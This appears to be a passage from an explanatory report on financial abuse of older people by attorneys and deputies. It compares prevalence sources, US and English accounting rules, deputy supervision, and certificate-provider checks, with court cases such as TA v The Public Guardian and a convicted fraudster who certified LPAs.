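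### Reports to banks, helplines and agencies

Reports of abuse can include people who are unable to answer a survey, but only if somebody else, such as a neighbour, a nurse or a bank cashier, notices a problem and reports it.

In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published an analysis of 1,051 reports that financial firms had filed with the government about suspected exploitation of older people. A fiduciary, such as an attorney or a guardian, was involved in 7% of them. The average loss was $50,200 when the victim knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger.

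The 7% is a share of the cases firms suspected, not the proportion of fiduciaries who steal. It may also understate fiduciaries' share of the abuse, because a sudden transfer to a stranger overseas looks odd to a bank, whereas an attorney is someone the bank has agreed to deal with. The difference in losses is more useful. A relative or attorney can take money from the same account for years, while a stranger may get only one or two payments before the victim or the bank objects. But the averages cover only cases that firms reported, and firms may be quicker to report a large family loss than a small one.

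Police figures are little help with this question. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Assessment of Administrative Data on Elder Abuse, Mistreatment, and Neglect* (2021) concludes that traditional American crime statistics underestimate elder abuse and lack the detail needed to understand it. As an alternative, it examines data from adult protective services, the state and local agencies that are often the first to respond. The federal health department has been compiling such data nationally. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the figures for 2016 to 2019 and noted that the department was giving states money and technical help to improve the data on who exploits older people and how.

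Even a complete set of reports would be hard to interpret, because reporting rises with publicity. According to the Australian institute, calls to a helpline in Victoria rose by 63% over seven years, with a jump in 2016 that analysts attributed to a royal commission on family violence. Financial abuse came up in 62% of those calls, but in the national survey only about one in seven of the people who reported any abuse reported financial abuse. People may be readier to ring a helpline about a missing £20,000 than about an insult, so the mix of calls may reflect what callers think a helpline can fix. The growing number of concerns that people raise with the OPG is hard to interpret for the same reasons.

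### One London borough

Having ruled out a prevalence survey, Dalley and colleagues looked closely at one London borough of about 311,000 people. English councils have a duty to look into suspected abuse of adults who need care, which they call safeguarding. The borough's figures for 2014–15 shrink at every stage:

1. The council received 351 alerts about financial or material abuse.
2. It opened 97 of them as cases.
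3. It concluded 52 during the year.
4. It found the concern at least partly substantiated in 17 of the 52, or a third. It rejected 22, could not decide 11, and stopped two at the person's request.

The borough's count of financial abuse cases that year could be 351, 97 or 17, depending on the stage at which cases are counted. None of these is the true number, because some cases still open at the end of the year would have turned out to be real, and many victims never came to the council's attention.

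Of the 52 people in the concluded cases, 36 lacked capacity, so the council's records covered the group missing from the surveys. Sixteen of the 36 were under 65; brain injuries and learning disabilities expose younger adults to the same risks. But the tables do not record whether the suspect held a power of attorney. The person knew the suspect in half of the cases, the suspect was a stranger in 15, and the remaining 11 involved social care support. The known suspects could include attorneys, along with friends, neighbours and relatives who had no legal authority.

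The report's figures for the police are inconsistent. Its summary puts police action at 5% of concluded financial cases, while a table records police involvement in nine of the 52, or 17%, and lists another 24 as "not applicable". "Action" may be narrower than "involvement", but the researchers do not explain the difference. Both figures are low, given that the council had substantiated a third of the concerns.

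The researchers also interviewed 17 people who worked on safeguarding in the borough. The chair of its safeguarding board said that a review of how the council recovered unpaid care charges had led to a significant rise in referrals. Staff chasing a debt had begun to ask why someone with an adequate income was not paying for her care. The figures could therefore rise without abuse becoming more common, and a council that did not connect unpaid charges with possible abuse would appear safer in the figures.

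### Thirty-four court cases

Dalley and colleagues turned to Court of Protection judgments for more detail on how relatives misuse money. They found 63 online from January to early November 2015 and analysed 34 about money and property, most of which concerned attorneys or deputies. Lush decided 32 of them. Three-quarters of the people at the centre of the cases were women, most had dementia, and 21 lived in care homes. The researchers identified actual or alleged financial abuse in 18 cases and a family dispute in 23, and 14 cases involved both.

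The judgments show how abuse comes to light and how attorneys explain themselves, but 18 out of 34 is not a rate of abuse among attorneys. The Public Guardian brought 18 of the cases, usually after an investigation, and families brought most of the others because they were already quarrelling. Lush remarked that more than 90% of applications to the court were uncontentious.

Several warning signs recur:

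- In at least 12 cases, someone managing the money had failed to keep or produce accounts.
- In 10 of the 21 cases involving care-home residents, the fees were in arrears.
- Some attorneys gave residents no weekly allowance for small purchases.
- Some mixed the person's money with their own or kept it in an account in their own name.

Unpaid fees seem to be the strongest of these signs. Eight of the 10 cases with arrears seemed to involve abuse, as did 10 of the other 24 if the researchers used the same definition throughout. Lush observed that arrears and a missing allowance went with more serious irregularities "with almost unerring monotony". Attorneys often said they were waiting to hear whether the National Health Service would pay for the care. Lush did not accept this, because the attorney could pay in the meantime and the health service would refund any overpayment. Somebody had taken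 all these cases to court, so a care home should treat arrears as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof of abuse.

Missing accounts are weaker evidence of abuse. The court dismissed four of the Public Guardian's applications, including one against attorneys who had not accounted properly for their father's money. They had been using it to support his wife, their mother, and Lush saw no sign of dishonesty. Researchers who counted every attorney with poor records as an abuser would have included this family.

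Another case of abuse might have gone uncounted if the police had not found a woman walking in the middle of the road late at night. The council then offered to assess her care needs, and her daughter, who was one of her attorneys, mentioned that her mother had given the family £75,000. The daughter said her mother had had the capacity to make the gift, but Lush found that the daughter had signed the cheques herself as attorney.

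The attorneys' explanations mostly rested on a sense of entitlement. Some thought being family was enough, and others thought they had earned the money by providing unpaid care. Many expected to inherit it anyway. A brother and sister had taken £22,553 and £19,926 from their mother's account, and according to the OPG's investigator, both felt entitled to take some of their inheritance while she was alive. The daughter in the £75,000 case reportedly asked "what's the harm" if her mother did not mind and was well cared for.

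Care fees can also tempt relatives to take money. Councils in England charge for social care according to a person's means, so relatives may feel that money left in the account will go to a care home instead of to them. Some give it away to bring the person below the limit for council help. This counts as deprivation of assets, and the council can assess the person as though they still had the money. After the £75,000 gift, the council assessed the mother as having notional capital of £92,465.54.

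An attorney can be affectionate and still commit financial abuse. One stepson visited his stepfather about once a week and described himself as "kind and caring". He had also paid his stepfather's money into his own account, taken out a credit card to spend it, let the care-home fees fall behind, and ignored requests for accounts. Lush accepted that he might be affectionate but called him "a hopeless attorney". If a survey interviewer had asked the stepfather whether anyone had mistreated him, he might well have mentioned only the visits.

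### Families who volunteer

Court files begin only after a complaint, and they leave out families who never sued. In the United States, Vincenti, Crittenden and colleagues have interviewed and surveyed family members about exploitation by relatives. The account of the man who sold his father-in-law's truck and tractor for cash comes from interviews that Vincenti and Ehmke drew on.

Participants in such studies select themselves, so any percentage drawn from them is unreliable. If 60 of 100 volunteers describe an attorney who stole, that does not mean that 60% of attorneys steal, because a daughter whose brother managed their father's money honestly has little reason to answer an advertisement about exploitation. The accounts also usually come from only one relative. In the English judgments, siblings often accused each other, and a researcher who had interviewed only one of them could have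 been confident in a mistaken account.

Volunteers can still show how abuse works. For instance, researchers may learn from a few dozen careful interviews that relatives tend to notice missing belongings before missing money. To find out whether that pattern is typical, they would need a comparison group, recruited in the same way, of families whose attorneys behaved well.

The table sets out what each source counts.

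| Source | What it counts | What it misses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatCen and King's College London, interviews in 2006 | People aged 66 and over who report financial abuse in the past year | Care homes, hospitals and people unable to be interviewed | 0.7% of 2,111 |
| US National Elder Mistreatment Study, 2010 | People aged 60 and over who report financial abuse by a relative | Abusers outside the family; people with cognitive decline | 5.2% of 5,777 |
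| Peterson and colleagues, 2014 | People aged 60 and over who report any of five kinds of exploitation | Anyone not cognitively intact or not living in the community | 2.7% of 4,156 in a year |
| Australian Institute of Family Studies, interviews in 2020 | People aged 65 and over who report financial abuse by someone they know | Care homes and people without the capacity for an interview | 2.1% of 7,000; no misused powers reported |
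| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2019 | Suspicions that financial firms reported | Whatever firms did not notice or report | 7% of 1,051 reports involved a fiduciary |
| Dalley and colleagues, London borough, 2014–15 | Financial concerns that the council concluded | Abuse that nobody referred; whether the suspect was an attorney | 17 of 52 at least partly substantiated |
| Dalley and colleagues, court cases, 2015 | Published judgments about money and property | Disputes that never reached a published judgment | Abuse found or alleged in 18 of 34 |
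| Vincenti, Crittenden and colleagues | Accounts from relatives who volunteer | Families who do not come forward | Detail about how abuse happens, but no rate |

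## Accounts and records that attorneys must keep, from 2006

Missing accounts were a recurring warning sign in the court cases that Dalley and colleagues studied. Without accounts, a relative can see that a balance has fallen but not whether the attorney spent the money on care or on themselves. Under both American and English law, attorneys are expected to keep records, but they normally do not have to show them until someone entitled to see them asks.

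### The American model act

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which NCCUSL approved in July 2006, sets out an attorney's duties in much more detail than the 1979 act it replaced. The older act set no standard of conduct, so some states expected ordinary care while others held attorneys to something like a trustee's standard. A survey of lawyers before the drafting drew 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. More than 70% wanted the law to set a default standard, to let principals change it, and to include safeguards against abuse. These wishes partly conflict, because a principal who can change the standard can also sign away a safeguard.

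In 2008 AARP published a report by Lori Stiegel and Ellen Klem that compared state laws with the new act and urged states to adopt its protections. In 2013 Keilitz and colleagues listed 13 states that had done so. Others have followed, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but Stiegel and Klem's criticism of the lack of outside oversight still applies.

Under section 114, the duties begin when the attorney accepts the role, which he can do simply by using the power. Besides the few duties that the principal cannot waive, the section sets default ones. Unless the document says otherwise, he must:

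- act loyally for the principal's benefit;
- avoid conflicts of interest that would impair his impartiality;
- show the care and competence that attorneys ordinarily show in similar circumstances;
- keep a record of all receipts, payments and transactions;
- cooperate with whoever makes the principal's health-care decisions;
- try to preserve her estate plan, if he knows what it is and it still serves her best interest.

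A mother can therefore sign a form that excuses her son from keeping records. She can also excuse him from liability for mistakes, though not for dishonesty or reckless indifference to her interests. But if he kept no records, it will be hard to prove that he was dishonest.

### Who can see the accounts and who can go to court

If the principal, her guardian or a protective agency asks for the records, the attorney must produce them within 30 days or explain in writing why he needs more time, in which case he has another 30 days. NCCUSL limited who can ask in order to protect the principal's privacy. It reasoned that a principal who has capacity should decide which of her children know what she spends.

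Section 116 allows a much larger group to ask a court to review the attorney's conduct:

- the principal and the attorney;
- a guardian, conservator or other fiduciary;
- the person who makes her health-care decisions;
- her spouse, parents and descendants;
- anyone who would inherit from her if she left no will;
- anyone who stands to receive property at her death, or who benefits from her trust and has a financial interest in her estate;
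- a protective agency;
- her caregiver, or anyone else who shows sufficient interest in her welfare;
- a bank or other party that the attorney has asked to accept the power.

NCCUSL accepts that a court petition may often be the only way to detect and stop the abuse of an incapacitated principal. But a daughter whose brother holds the power of attorney needs a reason to suspect him before she pays a lawyer, and she cannot see the accounts that might give her one.

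The court must dismiss the case if the principal asks, unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power of attorney. This protects a capable mother from interfering children, but it also lets a son who does all her shopping press her to have his sister's case dismissed.

### Special permission for gifts and beneficiary changes

Section 201 of the act requires express permission for gifts and beneficiary changes, even if the document lets the attorney do "all acts that a principal could do". The attorney also needs express permission to create or revoke a trust, add a right of survivorship to an account, or delegate his authority. Lawyers call these "hot powers", according to Keilitz and her colleagues. Even an attorney with permission to make gifts must stay within a limit for each recipient, which the principal can raise or lower.

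Under a second rule, an attorney who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant cannot give the principal's property to himself or to someone he must support unless the document allows it, even if he has permission to make gifts. For example, a neighbour with a gift clause could continue the principal's Christmas presents to her grandchildren but could not give her money to himself.

These rules make records much easier to judge. If a bank statement shows a $30,000 gift to the attorney and the document has no gift clause, nobody needs to guess what the principal would have wanted. But the second rule exempts the people who most often have the opportunity for abuse. Whitton notes that most people who financially exploit older people are close to them, usually relatives or caregivers.

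### English attorneys' accounts

Under the Code of Practice for England and Wales, financial attorneys must keep accounts of the transactions they carry out for the donor. Bank statements may be enough if the donor's affairs are simple, but an attorney who lets out three flats for the donor would need more detailed records.

The donor can ask for the accounts while she has capacity. Afterwards, two public bodies can demand them:

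1. The Public Guardian can require information and documents from an attorney who appears to have exceeded his authority or acted against the donor's best interests. This power comes from the 2007 regulations.
2. The Court of Protection can order an attorney to produce reports, accounts and records under section 23 of the Mental Capacity Act.

A sister who is not an attorney has no general right to see the accounts, so she must persuade one of these bodies to act. The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) investigates only if the donor lacks capacity, and its oversight ends when the donor dies. The donor's executor can then pursue the missing money, but families often choose the same person as attorney and executor.

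### When an attorney has no records

An attorney has to justify his spending, so gaps in his records count against him in court. In one recent case, a local authority told the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) that a donor's attorneys were neglecting her care and making large gifts from her money. The attorneys gave the OPG no accounts, so it got evidence from her financial institutions. The donor was in debt, and the OPG concluded that misappropriation was more likely than not. The court revoked both of her lasting powers of attorney and appointed a professional deputy.

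The OPG describes another case that looked similar at first. A care home had served an eviction notice on a resident because her attorneys had neither paid the fees nor supplied financial information. The attorneys turned out to have taken nothing, but had been overwhelmed by deciding whether to sell her house. With help, they arranged to defer the fees against its value.

In both cases the attorneys had failed to explain themselves, and investigators had to look at the accounts to tell the cases apart. Bank records can't fully replace an attorney's own, because they can show that someone withdrew £300 from a cash machine on 4 March but not whether the money was spent on shoes for the donor. The OPG can also ask an attorney for a revised account a few months later. This is one of the alternatives to court that it used to resolve a combined 5% of investigations in 2025 to 2026.

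### One year's ledger

Suppose Joyce lives in a care home and her nephew Neil is her attorney. He keeps this ledger for the year to 31 March 2026.

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Opening bank balance | £60,000 |
| Pensions and interest received | + £27,000 |
| Care-home fees | − £52,000 |
| Hairdresser, clothes and toiletries | − £2,400 |
| Armchair for Joyce's room | − £1,850 |
| Closing balance according to the ledger | £30,750 |
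| Closing balance on the bank statement | £26,550 |
| Missing | £4,200 |

Comparing the ledger with the bank statement, which accountants call reconciliation, reveals the missing £4,200 in a few minutes. The statement shows that the money left the account in twelve cash withdrawals of £350. Neil may have pocketed the cash, or he may equally have paid somebody to take Joyce out every week and forgotten to write it down.

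Reconciliation does not reveal that the armchair is in Neil's living room, because the £1,850 did leave Joyce's account, the ledger has a matching entry, and Neil has a genuine receipt from the shop. A reviewer would have to check the delivery address or visit Joyce and look for the chair. Neil could have hidden the £4,200 in the same way by entering £6,600 for the hairdresser, clothes and toiletries, although anyone who had seen the previous year's ledger might have questioned the increase.

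The check also covers only the accounts Neil chose to list. If Joyce had £25,000 at another bank and he left it out, the figures would still add up. An inventory from the day he took over would help, but only if someone else had confirmed it.

Reconciliation is better at catching careless attorneys than those who plan their thefts. It still helps against planned theft, because the attorney has to put a specific lie in writing that an investigator can later disprove.

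### North Carolina's compulsory accounts

For more than fifty years, North Carolina's default rule was that attorneys under durable powers had to file accounts with a court official. The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Provide for the Appointment of an Attorney in Fact* (1961) introduced durable powers to the state seven years after Virginia had adopted them, and surrounded them with formalities:

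1. The attorney registered the power at a county office, and it had no effect until he did.
2. Within 30 days he filed a copy with the clerk of the superior court, the state's main trial court.
3. He filed an inventory of the principal's property in his hands, annual accounts, and a final account when his authority ended.
4. The clerk audited these in the same way as the accounts of a dead person's estate. The fees came out of the principal's money.

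Any provisions on accounts in the document itself replaced the third step. The legislature rewrote the rules in 1983 and amended them in 2004. By then, under *Section 32A-11* of the North Carolina General Statutes (2012), the duty to file began only when the principal lost capacity, and the document could waive it altogether. An attorney with a waiver did not have to give the clerk a copy of the power.

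The waiver badly weakened the scheme. A principal might choose it for good reasons, such as privacy or saving the clerk's fees, but a dishonest nephew who found the form for his aunt could make sure it included a waiver. The clerk would then have no accounts to audit and no copy of the power on file. The people most likely to file were those whose documents happened not to mention accounts, whether or not they needed supervision.

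North Carolina ended routine filing on 1 January 2018, when its version of the model act took effect. The drafters' comments in the *North Carolina Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (North Carolina General Statutes) note that an attorney no longer has to register the power after the principal's incapacity, but do not explain why the requirement for annual accounts was also dropped. *Senate Bill 569*, a legislative staff analysis (Patterson, 2017), traces the text to several years' work by a committee of the state bar association. The simplest explanation for dropping the accounts is that the committee was adapting a model act that had no filing requirement.

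That cannot be the whole explanation, because the committee also departed from the model act, and several of its changes favoured attorneys. It removed protective agencies from the list of those who can demand an attorney's records. It also deleted the 30-day deadline, reasoning that court procedures for obtaining evidence made it unnecessary. Another change was stricter on attorneys, requiring them by default to account to the principal or to a person she had named. The legislature repealed that duty in December 2018, less than a year after it took effect, and instead let the named person ask for disclosure.

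An argument that Whitton takes from Boxx may help explain the preference for lighter rules. Boxx thought thorough monitoring would make a power of attorney so expensive and intrusive that it would effectively become a guardianship. She added that even where a state required supervision, an attorney could do much as he liked if the principal had no close friends or relatives to question him.

North Carolina now relies on people to complain about an attorney's conduct. Smith (2017) explains in *Judicial Relief under the New GS Chapter 32A* that the clerk can order an attorney to produce an account and evidence for any expenditure, and can hold him in contempt if he refuses. The clerk cannot award damages, so a relative who discovers a theft this way has to bring a second case in the superior court.

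North Carolina kept a filing rule for decades while letting people opt out of it. Nobody appears to have compared losses there with those in neighbouring states, before or after 2018, so the state's experience does not show whether compulsory accounts prevent theft.

In Utah, when Whitton wrote in 2007, an attorney who decided that the principal had lost capacity had to tell everyone with an interest in her affairs. Any of them could then ask in writing for annual accounts, unless the power of attorney waived that requirement. This cost the courts nothing, but it relied on the attorney to announce the incapacity, as did the registration of enduring powers in England.

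### How England supervises deputies

A deputy does much the same work as an attorney, but under supervision that no attorney faces.

| | Attorney under a lasting power | Deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the appointment | The donor | The Court of Protection |
| Records | Must keep them | Must keep them |
| Routine reports | None | Every year, to the OPG |
| Security against loss | None | Usually a bond |
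| Supervision fee | None | Yearly, from the person's money |

The bond is the only difference in the table that helps after money has been lost. It works like insurance, with the deputy paying a premium out of the person's money. If the deputy causes a loss, the company that issued the bond can be made to pay up to an amount set by the court, and may then try to recover the money from the deputy.

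The OPG counted 64,456 deputyships at the end of March 2026, 5.6% more than a year earlier. Annual reports arrived an average of 31 working days after the reporting period ended, within the 40-day target. Staff then took an average of 22 working days to review each one, missing the 15-day target, and the OPG blames the delay mainly on staffing and a growing caseload. If a deputy steals on the first day of the reporting year, more than fourteen months may pass before the OPG has reviewed the report that should reveal the theft.

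These figures measure speed and give little indication of how many false entries the reviewers catch. A reviewer at a desk has as much difficulty as anyone else in checking Neil's armchair, but the OPG does send visitors to some people under deputyship, and a visitor could notice that the chair was not there. Supervision also failed to stop the two deputies in *MJ and JM* from making improper gifts.

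American evidence on guardians is less encouraging. In 1987 Associated Press reporters examined more than 2,200 guardianship files nationwide and found that nearly half lacked at least one annual account. They did not check whether the accounts on file were true, and their findings are now almost forty years old. Twenty years later, Whitton was still warning that court supervision might be "more illusory than real" where reporting rules were minimal or courts had too little money to enforce them.

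### Lush's case for deputyship

In August 2017, a year after he retired from the Court of Protection, Denzil Lush told the BBC that he would never sign a lasting power of attorney. He preferred deputyship because a deputy must list the person's assets at the start, account for them every year and provide a bond. He also thought the government had promoted lasting powers without properly warning people about the risks.

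His critics replied that deputyship costs more and takes the choice away from the person concerned. In 2017, registering a lasting power cost £82. Applying to become a deputy cost £400, followed by a £100 assessment fee and usually £320 a year for supervision. Over ten years that comes to £3,700, excluding the bond premium and any lawyer's fees. A family would also have to wait, often for months, for the court to appoint someone, and care home bills would fall due in the meantime.

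The objection about choice is somewhat weaker than it looks, because courts often appoint a relative the person might have chosen anyway. But they do not have to, and someone who distrusts her eldest son can rule him out by naming her daughter in a lasting power of attorney.

Annual reports also might not catch a thief much sooner. Suppose the court had made Miss Buckley's niece a deputy on 17 January 2011, the day the OPG registered the lasting power. At the OPG's present average speed, staff would have finished reviewing her first annual report at about the end of March 2012. The OPG received the first complaint about her that April. A bond would have made more difference, since it could have replaced some of the missing money. An order forbidding the niece to sell the house without the court's permission would also have made more difference.

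Lush was right that a deputy's duties protect people in ways that a lasting power does not. But extending them to every attorney would be a very large undertaking. If a million powers were in active use, the OPG would receive more than fifteen times as many annual reports as it does now. It is already missing its target for reviewing them. Most of the reports would come from honest relatives, and the extra duties would probably lead some relatives to decline to serve.

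A donor can get part of the benefit without a court by requiring, in her lasting power of attorney, that the attorney send yearly accounts and bank statements to her accountant or to another of her children. In Joyce's case, an accountant might have charged a few hundred pounds a year and would have found the missing £4,200. A niece who visited every month would have been more likely than the accountant to notice that there was no armchair.

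## The certificate provider's check at signing, from 2007

Before an LPA can take effect, an independent person, called the certificate provider, has to confirm that the donor understands it and that nobody has tricked or pressured her into making it. Enduring powers had no such check. The check introduced in 2007 was less strict than the solicitor's and doctor's certificates that the Law Commission had once proposed, because a friend could provide the certificate. At first a donor needed two providers if she named nobody to be told about the registration, but since July 2015 one has been enough in every case.

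### The three matters

Paragraph 2(1)(e) of Schedule 1 to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires a certificate that, in the provider's opinion, three things are true when the donor signs:

1. She understands the purpose of the LPA and the scope of the authority it gives.
2. Nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to induce her to make it.
3. Nothing else would prevent the document from creating an LPA.

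A donor does not understand the scope of the document if she thinks it only lets her son collect her pension, when it also lets him sell her house. Fraud would include telling her that the form is an application for a bus pass. Pressure is harder to recognise, because a mother who depends on her son for meals may agree to whatever he suggests even if he never threatens her. The third matter covers any other legal obstacle, such as a financial attorney who is bankrupt or under 18.

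The paragraph does not use the words "mental capacity", but judges have assumed that the provider considers it. Campaigners proposed clarifying the rule on this point while Parliament was debating the Powers of Attorney Act 2023, but their proposals failed, according to the legal website *Mental Capacity Law and Policy*.

### Who can give the certificate

Under the 2007 regulations, a provider must either have known the donor personally for at least two years or reasonably consider themselves competent to judge the three matters because of their professional skills and expertise. The regulations give doctors, solicitors, barristers, social workers and independent mental capacity advocates as examples of the second kind. The Society of Will Writers' *Back to Basics*, guidance from a membership body for people who draft wills, adds that a provider must be at least 18 and act independently.

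The regulations bar people who are likely to have an interest in the result:

- the attorneys, and anyone the donor has appointed in another lasting or enduring power, even one she has revoked;
- members of the donor's family or of an attorney's family;
- business partners and employees of the donor or an attorney;
- anyone who owns, manages or works in the care home where the donor lives, and their relatives.

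These rules do not disqualify the attorney's friends. If the donor's son is her attorney, his oldest friend can certify her LPA if that friend has known her for two years. The donor is supposed to choose the provider herself, but a son who fills in the form for her may well suggest a name.

### A careful interview

The Office of the Public Guardian's *Make and register your lasting power of attorney* tells providers to discuss the document with the donor in private, without the attorneys, but does not prescribe a script. Suppose Doris, who is 81, wants to appoint her son Alan and asks Helen, a former colleague, to be her certificate provider. Helen will learn most from questions that Doris cannot answer with just "yes".

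| Matter | What Helen could ask | An answer that should worry her |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What could Alan do with this? Could he sell the house? How would you stop him? | "It's only for paying the gas bill." |
| Fraud or pressure | Whose idea was it? Why Alan and not your daughter? What if you waited a month? | "He says he won't come any more unless I sign." |
| Other obstacles | Have you read it all? Have you made one before? Does Alan have money troubles? | "I've only seen the page I have to sign." |

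The certificate is about Doris's state of mind when she signs. If Helen talks to her on Monday and Doris signs on Thursday with only Alan present, Helen can't know whether he pressured her. It is safest for Helen to finish the interview, watch Doris sign and then complete the certificate straight away. Helen can also witness Doris's signature, and the attorneys sign last.

If Doris's answers are vague, Helen can come back on a better day or suggest a doctor's assessment. She can also refuse to sign.

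### *TA v The Public Guardian*

The courts had to decide what happens when a provider signs without asking such questions. The donor, called KA in the judgment, was 92 and had a daughter, TA, and two sons. Dunkley notes in *Importance Of The Duties Of The Certificate Provider* that KA made a financial LPA in June 2019 appointing all three children, and revoked it in July 2020. In January 2021 she made a new one appointing only TA. In April she made a health and welfare LPA, again with TA as sole attorney. The OPG registered both 2021 LPAs.

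The certificate provider was a family friend who had once been TA's mother-in-law. She had known KA for more than fifty years, according to the law firm Wrigleys, so she satisfied the two-year rule.

That September one of the sons instructed solicitors to replace the two LPAs with new ones appointing all three children. The solicitor who visited KA concluded that she no longer had the capacity to make them. The Public Guardian then investigated how KA had come to make the existing LPAs, and wrote to the friend. Wyard (2024), in *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update*, quotes her reply: "I just asked her if she was happy about it, and she was." They had spoken by telephone, and the friend thought KA's partner had probably been in the room. KA had sounded cheerful and like her usual self, but had not told the friend whom she wanted as her attorneys or how they should act.

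The friend seems to have been entirely frank, and nothing in her reply suggests that she meant to help anyone cheat. But she had not asked KA what the documents would allow TA to do. KA's partner was also probably listening, which would have made it hard for the friend to find out whether anyone was pressuring KA.

The Public Guardian applied to cancel both LPAs. At first instance Judge McCabe held that the Act required "the provision of an opinion, not merely the witnessing of a signature", so the provider had to take some steps to satisfy herself about the three matters. One question about whether KA was happy was not enough. McCabe denied that she was opening "vast floodgates" or imposing technical duties. In her view, a provider only had to use common sense and make sure the opinion was reasonable.

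TA appealed. Her barrister argued that the Act requires a certificate, that the LPAs contained one, and that the court could not examine the basis for it. The argument had some practical basis. Banks and attorneys rely on registered LPAs for years, and treating a signed certificate as conclusive would have spared them disputes about what someone said on the telephone years earlier.

Mrs Justice Lieven dismissed the appeal in December 2023. Her judgment reached that result in stages:

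1. The Act prescribes the content of the certificate, which is that the provider holds an opinion on three specific matters.
2. A provider who has not formed that opinion, for instance because she never spoke to the donor, cannot give a valid certificate.
3. Section 22 of the Act lets the court determine whether a document meets the requirements for an LPA. The court can therefore check whether the provider really formed the opinion.
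4. If the right form of words were enough, the requirement would become "a nonsense".

Lieven also said the check should be taken seriously at the start because the court can cancel a defective LPA later only if somebody raises the matter, and often nobody will. The donor may have no one else who is concerned for her, and the OPG may know nothing of the circumstances. Capacity alone would not protect her either, since a capable donor might sign an LPA without reading it.

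WTLR's law report *TA v The Public Guardian* (2024) records that nobody argued on appeal that the friend had formed the necessary opinion. Both LPAs were therefore invalid, and the court did not need to find that TA had pressured her mother or misused any money. In December 2021 KA appeared to want all three children to act together, but a solicitor had already doubted her capacity by then, so this is only weak evidence that she wanted a different arrangement eleven months earlier.

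The ruling was right about the Act, but other people bore the consequences of the friend's mistake. If the solicitor's assessment was correct, KA could not make another LPA, and she had revoked the one from 2019, so her family would have needed a deputy for her finances. An honest attorney could lose his authority in the same way because of a conversation he was not supposed to attend.

Wyard advises solicitors who act as providers to keep a detailed note of their questions, the donor's answers and why those answers justified their opinion. If a client's friend is to give the certificate, he says the solicitor should provide written advice to help the friend do it properly. Families who fill in the forms at home have only the official guidance. Nobody knows how many registered LPAs were certified on the basis of a telephone call like KA's.

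### The convicted fraudster who certified LPAs

KA's friend was eligible to be a certificate provider but did not do what the role required. In 2026 the Court of Protection considered whether a man who presented himself as a professional was eligible to act as one. Rose (2026) reports the decision, [2026] EWCOP 47, in *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"*.

In 2013 a court convicted Robert Clive Pannell of defrauding a company and its creditors, sentenced him to five years in prison, and disqualified him as a company director for seven years. In 2016 he promised the Insolvency Service that he would not be a director until 2029. He changed his name to Robert Cornford the same year, and has since been a director in breach of both the disqualification and the promise. After prison he became a self-employed will writer, and he belonged to the Society of Will Writers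 from June 2020 to January 2023.

Cornford certified the LPAs in late 2020 or early 2021. None of the three donors in the proceedings had chosen him as a personal acquaintance, and one had met him on a market stall, so his certificates depended on his professional skills and expertise. The problem was discovered only because a county court judge told Judge Hilder, the senior judge of the Court of Protection, of worries about Cornford's work. Hilder ordered the OPG to investigate.

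Cornford said the law treated him as having paid his debt and that he should be free to rebuild his life. Hilder saw "a significant dissonance" between his view of himself and what his criminal record indicated. She also found that he had been evasive about the conviction.

His record mattered because the regulations require a professional provider to "reasonably" consider himself competent to make the judgments in the certificate, so his own confidence is not enough. Hilder held that a conviction for fraud was incompatible with the role, and cancelled six LPAs. Part of a provider's task is to assure strangers that no fraud is taking place, and it is hard to see how a man with a recent conviction for fraud could reasonably think that they should take his word for it. The argument that he was rehabilitated was weak, because his conviction did not become spent (meaning that the law would generally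 let him keep it to himself) until November 2025, almost five years after he signed.

A provider whose conviction was already spent would have a better argument. The reasoning also does not obviously extend to personal acquaintances, who need not claim any expertise. If Cornford had been a donor's neighbour for two years, the regulations would not expressly have barred him.

In October 2026 another 24 cases were waiting to be considered in light of the decision. Some of the donors may have understood their LPAs well. Those who still have capacity can make new ones, though they will have to pay another fee and wait again. Any who have since lost capacity will depend on the court, as KA did.

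### How the will writers' society missed him

The Society of Will Writers says part of its purpose is to vet practitioners through "stringent entry and ongoing requirements". Its managing director, Anthony Belcher, told the OPG by email that the society would not admit anyone who had committed fraud. But he also said it did not ask applicants about spent convictions or previous names. Without Cornford's earlier name, a search for his record would probably have found nothing.

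The rule about spent convictions cannot explain the failure because, as Hilder pointed out, Cornford's conviction was unspent throughout his membership. Cornford said that nobody asked him about convictions or gave him a form to complete when he joined as an affiliate member, and that he later confirmed the conviction to Belcher in person and stayed a member. He resigned in January 2023 instead of following recommendations made after a customer's complaint. Hilder told the society to close the gap in its procedures if it "wishes to be taken seriously in its stated purpose".

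Will writing is not a reserved legal activity in England and Wales, so people can sell it without belonging to a professional body. A customer at a market stall may take a society's logo as proof that somebody has checked the seller, but in this case it meant only that he had joined the society.

### What the interview cannot catch

Even an excellent interview assesses the donor only on the day it takes place. A paper by the Society of Conservative Lawyers describes a woman who gave her nephew a power of attorney in August 2017. He squandered around £600,000 of her money on holidays, cars and Bitcoin. She became suspicious and revoked the power in June 2020. If a certificate provider had asked her in 2017 why she trusted him, she might have given a sensible answer. The law lets a capable adult choose an attorney unwisely, and it is not the provider's job to investigate the attorney's character.

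The OPG does not observe the interview and receives only a signature, so the friend's certificate for KA looked as good as one based on an hour's conversation. Identity checks planned under the 2023 Act can help establish who signed a document, but not what anyone discussed beforehand.

Refusals go unrecorded too. If Helen declines to certify Doris's LPA, she has no duty to report it, and Alan can ask someone less strict. There is therefore no reliable count of refusals, which would be the best evidence that the check stops bad LPAs. There is also no reliable count of certificates that courts have overturned. The two LPAs in *TA* and the six in the Cornford cases show that it happens, but they came to court through a family dispute and a chance referral, so they can't be used to estimate how common bad certificates are.

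A careless provider also faces little deterrent. According to the will-writing blog *Who can be an LPA Certificate Provider?*, court action is unlikely even against someone who knowingly signs a false certificate. A solicitor could face professional discipline, but this doesn't apply to a lay provider such as a neighbour.

### Scotland, New South Wales and Florida

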